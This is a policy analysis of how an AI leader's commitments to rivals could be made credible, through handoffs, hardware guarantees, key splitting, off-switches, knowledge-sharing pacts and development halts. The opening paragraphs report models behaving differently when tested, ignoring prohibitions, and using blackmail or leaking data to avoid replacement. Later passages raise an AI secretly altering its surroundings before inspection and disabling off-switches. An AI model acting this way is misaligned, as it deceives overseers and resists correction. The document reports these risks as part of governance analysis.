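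Maas and Olasunkanmi describe two failures that would matter for a treaty. Some models change their behavior when they recognize a test, so inspectors could approve a model that would later break the rules. Models have also ignored clear prohibitions that conflicted with what they treated as their main goal. In some tests, leading models resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement, often despite direct commands not to. Similarly, an AI used by the body that receives control might put an order to save money above the payments that the body owed the former leader.

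Even if a model passed every test, a rival could not be sure that it would always refuse to help break a treaty. If a model refuses all of 1,000 forbidden requests, inspectors can be about 95% sure that it would accept fewer than 0.3% of similar ones. That may be good enough to prevent accidents, but an owner that wants to break the treaty can keep asking. If each attempt had a 0.3% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. An owner that has the weights may not even need to ask repeatedly, since retraining can cheaply remove a model's refusals, as Patell and Guest note. So far, alignment training can help an honest government keep its AI within a treaty, but it cannot stop a government determined to break it.

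### Chips that enforce the rules

A chip could block a forbidden task even if the model running on it would carry it out. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure for AI chips, with an extra processor inside that checks how the chip is used and can enforce agreed rules. The rules might limit how much computing power goes into training a model or where a chip can operate. The device could also let outsiders test a model without either side learning the other's secrets.

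In a handoff, such rules could reserve a fixed share of the receiving body's chips for the former leader. The rules would protect the former leader only if the receiving body could not change them alone, so any update should need approval from both. Both would also have to trust the device that enforces the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers agreeing on an existing design, developing one together or using redundant designs. If each side built its own device and a chip ran only when both devices approved, a hidden flaw in one device would not be enough to break the rules.

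*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers both devices built into new chips and devices added to existing ones. Chips without a device would remain a problem for years. Suppose that from now on every new chip has a device and the world's AI computing power doubles every year. If nobody modified or scrapped the old chips, they would still provide half the total after one year and an eighth after three. That eighth would equal all the AI computing power in the world today, and better algorithms would let its owner do more with it.

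Patell and Guest wrote in February 2026 that the technology might still take "several years" to develop, and early versions may have to compromise on security. Laggards may not be able to wait that long. In the invented timeline, the laggard had to act by year 3, so a device ready in year 4 would come too late to prevent a contest.

### Splitting the weights

The same devices could encrypt a model's weights so that only certain other chips can decrypt them. Several parties could then share the key. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a key so that, say, any three of five holders can reconstruct it but two cannot. With that split, three of the other holders could reconstruct the key without the former leader. If the key always required the former leader's part, the former leader could veto any use of the model.

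The veto lasts only as long as the chips keep needing the key. If the holders can unlock the model once and then run it indefinitely, the former leader has no protection after that. If the chips need a new approval every week, the former leader can stop the model by withholding its part of the key. It would need the same right over every later model. The chips must also be secure while they are running, because they have to decrypt the weights to use them, and anyone who copied the decrypted weights would no longer need the key.

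### Weapons and assets that lock themselves

Patell and Guest also consider active shields, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler for weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. For example, a weapon might fire only after an enemy had attacked. Such weapons would have to make up a large part of a country's arsenal, because rivals would otherwise worry about the rest. The owner would have reason to fake an attack to unlock its weapons, and an enemy would have reason to hide a real attack to keep them locked. In negotiations, each side might push for a trigger it secretly knew how to fool.

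A limit on location would be simpler, since a missile that shuts down over a rival's territory only has to determine its position. Many nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent their crews from firing them without authorization, but these locks don't restrain the government that controls the codes. Active shields could protect a former leader from invasion, but not from a cut in its revenue.

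Automatic degradation would punish an attacker by damaging or locking its own assets. If sensors detected that a country had struck first, a switch could cut the power to its military data centers. Unlike escrow, this would not depend on a third party being brave enough to impose the penalty. But a false alarm could be disastrous, and a rival might try to cause one. If the chance of a false alarm were 1% each year, the chance of at least one in 20 years would be about 18%.

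The closest precedent that Patell and Guest mention is a legal one, the "snapback" clause of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a party to the deal reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block their return. France, Germany and Britain used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later. But Russia and China rejected the move as invalid, and each government still decided whether to enforce the sanctions.

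### Later models, hidden systems and new inventions

A guarantee that covers today's AI may not cover the next generation, which today's AI will help to build. Patell and Guest suggest that a model could refuse to help develop any successor that lacked the same guarantee. But if each generation had a 95% chance of passing the guarantee on, the guarantee would have only a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. To keep that chance above the 83% that the leader needed in the earlier example, each generation would need a more than 98% chance of passing the guarantee on.

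Binding an AI permanently to the bargain would be dangerous, because developers need to be able to change its goals if they discover a mistake. An AI that always respected sovereignty might protect a government that was murdering its own citizens, and a payment formula that seems fair today could look absurd in an economy a hundred times larger. The terms could allow changes if the former leader agreed. This would protect the former leader from the receiving body, but the leader could also demand concessions before letting the body fix a dangerous flaw.

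Rivals would also have to believe that no secret systems exist outside the guarantee. Maas and Olasunkanmi think many states would struggle to hide large data centers, because intelligence agencies can look for signs such as unusual electricity use. Inspectors could check that the weights in known data centers match an approved model. But Leskelä points out that an AI system could secretly change something important in its surroundings before it opened itself to inspection. If inspectors were 90% sure about the known systems and 90% sure that there were no others, their overall confidence would be about 81%. That would be barely enough for the laggard in the first example and slightly too low for the leader.

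Inventions are harder to control than models. An AI that refuses to design weapons could still develop a better underwater sensor for marine biologists. Its owner's navy could then use the sensor to find a rival's submarines, and the AI's rules could not prevent that. Patell and Guest note that a guarantee might therefore have to restrict any research with possible military uses, which could rule out a lot of valuable science. A former leader worried mainly about its payments and access would need such a broad restriction less than a laggard that feared for its survival.

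### Would many off-switches bring security or paralysis?

If technology can't guarantee the bargain, other states might enforce it. Multi-sovereign deterrence would give every member of a joint body a share in the means to halt dangerous AI development, including development by the body itself. The proposal builds on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals threaten to sabotage any state that tries to build superintelligence alone.

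The body would concentrate most of the world's frontier computing power at a few sites and could cut off members that broke the rules. The members would also have remote off-switches for AI chips, which a large minority could use without the body's consent. The proposed threshold is around 30%, low enough that a group of states could not protect a dangerous project by refusing to act. As a last resort, a single state could attack a data center with missiles, so the sites would be far from cities to limit deaths.

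The threshold makes a large difference. Suppose the body has ten members who each have one vote and decide independently. Every year, each member has a 5% chance of wanting to halt the body for a bad reason, such as an unrelated trade dispute. If a project is dangerous, each has a 60% chance of being willing to stop it.

| Members needed for a halt | Chance of an unjustified halt each year | Chance of stopping a dangerous project |
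|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 99% |
| 6 | Under 0.01% | 63% |

With these invented figures, a threshold of three provides nearly as much security as letting any member act alone, and it causes very little paralysis. But real governments don't decide independently. If three close allies always acted together, the chance of an unjustified halt would be at least 5% a year. Allies might also protect each other's dangerous projects. Members would also rarely have equal votes. Under MacAskill's plan, a 30% threshold would let the United States stop everything by itself, while China, with at most about 24% of the votes, would need a partner.

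An off-switch that the former leader could use alone could help it in fairly small disputes. Suppose the receiving body cuts the former leader's payments from 0.56 to 0.46 a year. If the former leader stopped all the AI for a month, it would lose about 0.04 and everyone else would lose about 0.045. If the body then restored the old payments, the former leader would make up its loss in less than five months. Destroying the data centers would be a much less believable threat, since the former leader would lose its remaining income too. But if every member could stop the AI over its own complaints, the losses from halts might soon exceed the amounts in dispute. If a halt required three members to agree, the former leader would have to persuade two others to risk their own benefits on its behalf.

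The right to launch missiles partly undermines the threshold, because one well-armed state could still act alone. The right might also give little protection against a superpower, because few governments would bomb data centers in the United States or China over a broken promise to someone else. Some RAND researchers doubt MAIM for the same reason. Outside enforcers, like the guarantors of civil war settlements, need enough power to punish a cheater and enough of a stake in the agreement to be willing to do it.

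Halting the known data centers would also give any secret project a chance to catch up, and an off-switch could not recover weights that someone had already copied. The biggest problem is that a body with the world's best AI might find a way to disable the switches. Members could test them regularly by shutting down one site at a time for an hour. The former leader would at least learn from a failed test that it had lost this protection, perhaps while the other members could still respond.

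## Could sharing knowledge or benefits replace a transfer of control?

A leader could keep control and give laggards knowledge, money or access to its models in return for accepting this. Alternatively, every side could agree to stop developing more advanced AI, so there would be no race to win. Either way, the leader would not have to trust another body with control, but laggards would have to trust the leader to keep providing the benefits or not to resume development.

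### Knowledge in exchange for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a bargain in which the laggard gives up pursuing one powerful technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The idea comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that renounce nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear energy.

In the model, two states accumulate AI knowledge, and the leader is some number of discoveries ahead. In each period a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. At some unknown point, a new discovery turns out to be transformative AI. The state that reaches it first gains in every later period, and the other state loses. Ordinary discoveries are valuable too. A state keeps the whole benefit of knowledge that only it has, while the two split the benefit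 of knowledge they share.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard starts doing research, both go back to racing permanently. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets tested knowledge without doing research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

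The pact works only if the gap is the right size. In one of the paper's examples, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery that is new to both states has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. The harm from losing the race is four times the benefit of winning it. The chances of winning in the table follow from these figures.

| Laggard's distance behind, in discoveries | Its chance of winning an open race | Does the laggard accept the pact? | Does the leader accept? |
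|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | No | Yes |
| 2 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 17% | Yes | No |

A laggard that is one discovery behind would rather try to win. A leader that is three ahead is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself, since if it shared one, it would lose half of that discovery's value in every later period. The two sides would also have to agree on how large the gap is, which is hard when each can misjudge the other's progress.

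The pact needs high stakes. If losing the race were only as bad as winning is good, the leader in this example would refuse to share at any gap, because it would have less to fear from a race. The pact also depends on the value of ordinary discoveries. If that value is low, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out without payment, and if it is very high, the pact is impossible whatever the gap.

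### Why the pact enforces itself, and where it stops

Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader always has a reason to keep sharing. If the leader instead pays the laggard to stay out, the gap grows with every discovery, until the leader has so little to fear that it can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before the gap gets that large, and a leader that expects this will stop paying even earlier, so the deal can unravel before it begins. Stafford and Trager find that this happens when discoveries are frequent but transformative AI is probably far away. In other cases payments work, sometimes even where sharing knowledge fails. Replacing ongoing payments with a single large one doesn't help, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

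The pact can survive some secrecy. In one extension of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, but an accident would expose it. Cheating may still not be worthwhile if accidents are likely or transformative AI is far off. In another extension, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares discoveries on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but an unlucky leader may have nothing new to share on time. The laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating, so the pact collapses.

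The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty fits the model fairly well. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology. Other countries objected, including several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 could build a bomb within ten years. By June 1968, the text also promised them civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have. But some studies cited in the paper found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. Many of the countries that gave up the bomb also had a superpower's protection, which nobody could offer China.

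Two features of the model may make it too optimistic about AI. One is that both states make discoveries at the same rate, however far apart they are. RAND, by contrast, describes a "decisive economic advantage", in which better AI, wider use and reinvestment reinforce one another until rivals can no longer catch up. If the leader in the example made discoveries twice as often as the laggard, a laggard two discoveries behind would win an open race about 0.2% of the time instead of 24%, so its threat to resume racing would be nearly worthless.

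The other is that the game ends when the leader reaches transformative AI. The leader doesn't share that last discovery, and the laggard's loss is a fixed amount that both sides know beforehand. A real laggard would not know how much it would lose, because the leader would decide that afterwards, when the laggard could no longer threaten to race. The pact can therefore hold a leader to its commitments until it reaches transformative AI, but it can't protect a laggard from what the leader does next.

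### Benefits or power?

Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from power-sharing, which makes the recipient significantly stronger. Giving others money, new medicines or monitored use of the leader's models is usually benefit-sharing, while giving them model weights, offensive weapons or a veto over what the leader trains or releases is power-sharing.

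Shared benefits may be enough for countries with no realistic chance of leading in AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) presents shared AI resources as a way to attract such countries into an agreement. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* predicts that these arrangements will reinforce the dominance of the United States and China. Many governments might accept them anyway, because they have no frontier program to give up.

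China would give up far more. Justen doubts that benefits alone would persuade it to stop developing extremely advanced AI, since the United States could later break the agreement and leave China with little in return.

In the invented timeline, the leader's breakthrough would let it cut the laggard's share to about 0.04 a year. If the leader had already handed over enough chips and weights to keep the laggard's chance of winning at 30%, the laggard could secure 0.24, but the leader could secure only 0.56 instead of 0.76. The laggard's benefits are safer only because the leader has given up some of its power, and a transfer this large is already a partial handoff of control.

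Even money can become power, because the laggard can spend it on chips or weapons. The leader can't easily take back a payment it has already made, and Justen notes that very lucrative, irrevocable payments start to look like power-sharing. Equity stakes in AI companies are easier to take back, because the leader's government can tax or seize them.

A laggard that fears for its survival needs something that still works after the leader has turned hostile. Access to models on the leader's servers isn't enough, since the leader can cut it off in a day. Defensive technology that the laggard runs itself is better. Justen suggests early warning systems, help with cybersecurity, and defenses against missiles and biological weapons. But better missile defenses could upset nuclear deterrence, and a defense built with this year's AI may not stop a weapon designed with next year's. The laggard would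 also have to check that the leader had not hidden a flaw in the system.

Countries that expect a reward for slowing down may speed up first to get a larger one. Justen also warns that sharing technology can spread dangerous abilities, as the American "Atoms for Peace" program may have done with nuclear weapons.

Justen suggests, among other things, that China could halt its frontier program without dismantling it, and restart if the United States broke the agreement. This would preserve the laggard's threat, as sharing knowledge does in Stafford and Trager's model. It would protect China only while a restarted program could still catch up.

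### What if nobody advances?

An agreement to halt AI development would be meant to prevent the breakthrough that makes promises so hard to believe. The draft by Scher and colleagues, which would give the United States and China a veto each, bans new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. This limit was already below the frontier when they wrote the draft in 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had taken about three times as many operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

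Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to a declared facility. Sixteen of these chips were worth about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms. Each year, such research has cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's amount, so a limit on training alone would soon lose its effect.

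Under a halt, the leader would keep its weights, its staff and, subject to inspection, its chips. It could keep running its existing models, and no rival could legally train equally large ones. But it would lose the future lead that its investors are paying for. The leader would therefore give up less in some ways than it would in a handoff, but a halt would also eliminate that lead instead of passing it to someone else.

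A halt could remove the laggard's reason to attack. In the invented timeline, it would prevent the breakthrough that led the laggard to start a contest, so the laggard could wait. The leader would be giving up the breakthrough, so it would agree only if it considered the breakthrough too dangerous or expected the laggard to attack. Scher and colleagues rely mainly on the danger, and consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable.

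### The commitment problems that a halt leaves

A halt makes secret work more rewarding, because a cheater would have no competitors. This doesn't matter if every government believes that superintelligence would destroy its maker. But a government that thinks it could control superintelligence would have a stronger reason to cheat than in an open race.

The hidden project might not need to be very large. According to the draft, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations. At that rate, about 6,000 of them could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a hundred times the limit, in six months. The chips would have cost roughly $190 million in 2025, which is little for a major power.

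The draft lets countries request inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours and up to 20 inspections per country each year. But the United States and China must both approve each one, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then depend on its spies, whistleblowers (who are offered asylum under the draft), and, as a last resort, the right to sabotage or bomb an illegal project. Using that right against a superpower would be as hard as carrying out the threats behind MAIM.

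*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests acting before secret projects exist. Governments could track all AI chips and ban data centers in bunkers or on submarines. These steps would also help with a handoff, since laggards would otherwise worry that the leader had kept some chips back.

A country could also withdraw. It would then have to surrender its large clusters or make them permanently unusable, but nobody could easily force a superpower to do so. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft, such as kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. They also recognize that a country that keeps its chips could restart quickly. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a restart might take a decade or more.

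Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, found no clear case of major powers limiting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The major powers did ban biological weapons, but they had nuclear weapons, and British analysts thought biological ones would add almost nothing to deterrence. The ban has no verification system, and the Soviet Union broke it. If AI could do things that no existing weapon can, halting its development would need a new motive for arms control. Fear of losing control of AI might provide one, because countries that abandon a weapon have rarely believed that it might act against them.

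The sides would also have to agree on when to resume. A halt could last for decades, and a lead of a few months might mean little by then. The laggard could use the time to train engineers and build chip factories under inspection, so the leader would have reason to end the halt early and the laggard to prolong it. Finke notes that states expecting large benefits from AI will care more about choosing a condition that accurately shows when it is safe to resume. Under the draft, either the United States or China could veto ending the halt.

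One condition that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the restrictions is the creation of a cautious development project under global monitoring. If this project replaced national ones, the leader would still face the problem of handing over control, perhaps with a smaller lead to bargain with, but it would have had more time to design safeguards.

A late start would make the halt harder too. The draft focuses on preventing new training. If companies had already built models that could automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people used those models, which would require more invasive inspections.

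### The case for leaving control where it is

If a leader keeps control and makes believable promises of restraint, nobody has to build a new institution, move the model weights or trust a director who might seize power. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that powerful states tend to fear international monopolies and limits on their technology, because rivals might cheat or capture the institution in charge. These states find it easier to support rules that keep a technology from spreading, since such rules preserve their lead.

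Patell and Guest argue that restraint would also serve the leader's interests by making a preventive war less likely. At some points in the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces to promote stability rather than to maximize its chance of winning a nuclear war. Laggards that expect to catch up would need to believe in the leader's restraint only until they had caught up.

However, the power shift and type shift problems would still apply to the leader's promises. In an earlier example, a laggard could tolerate a 10% risk that the leader would turn aggressive. If that risk were 5% a year, the total would pass 10% in the third year. A laggard that expected to need ten years to catch up would face a risk of about 40%.

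Rivals may also fear that one national leader will secretly decide to strike first with advanced AI, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out. A joint project would make this harder, because the partners would have to tell one another when a large training run would start, how long it would last and how much computing power it would use. A leader in AI that wanted to keep control could offer its rivals the same information, but they would have no partner inside the project to tell them if it was false.
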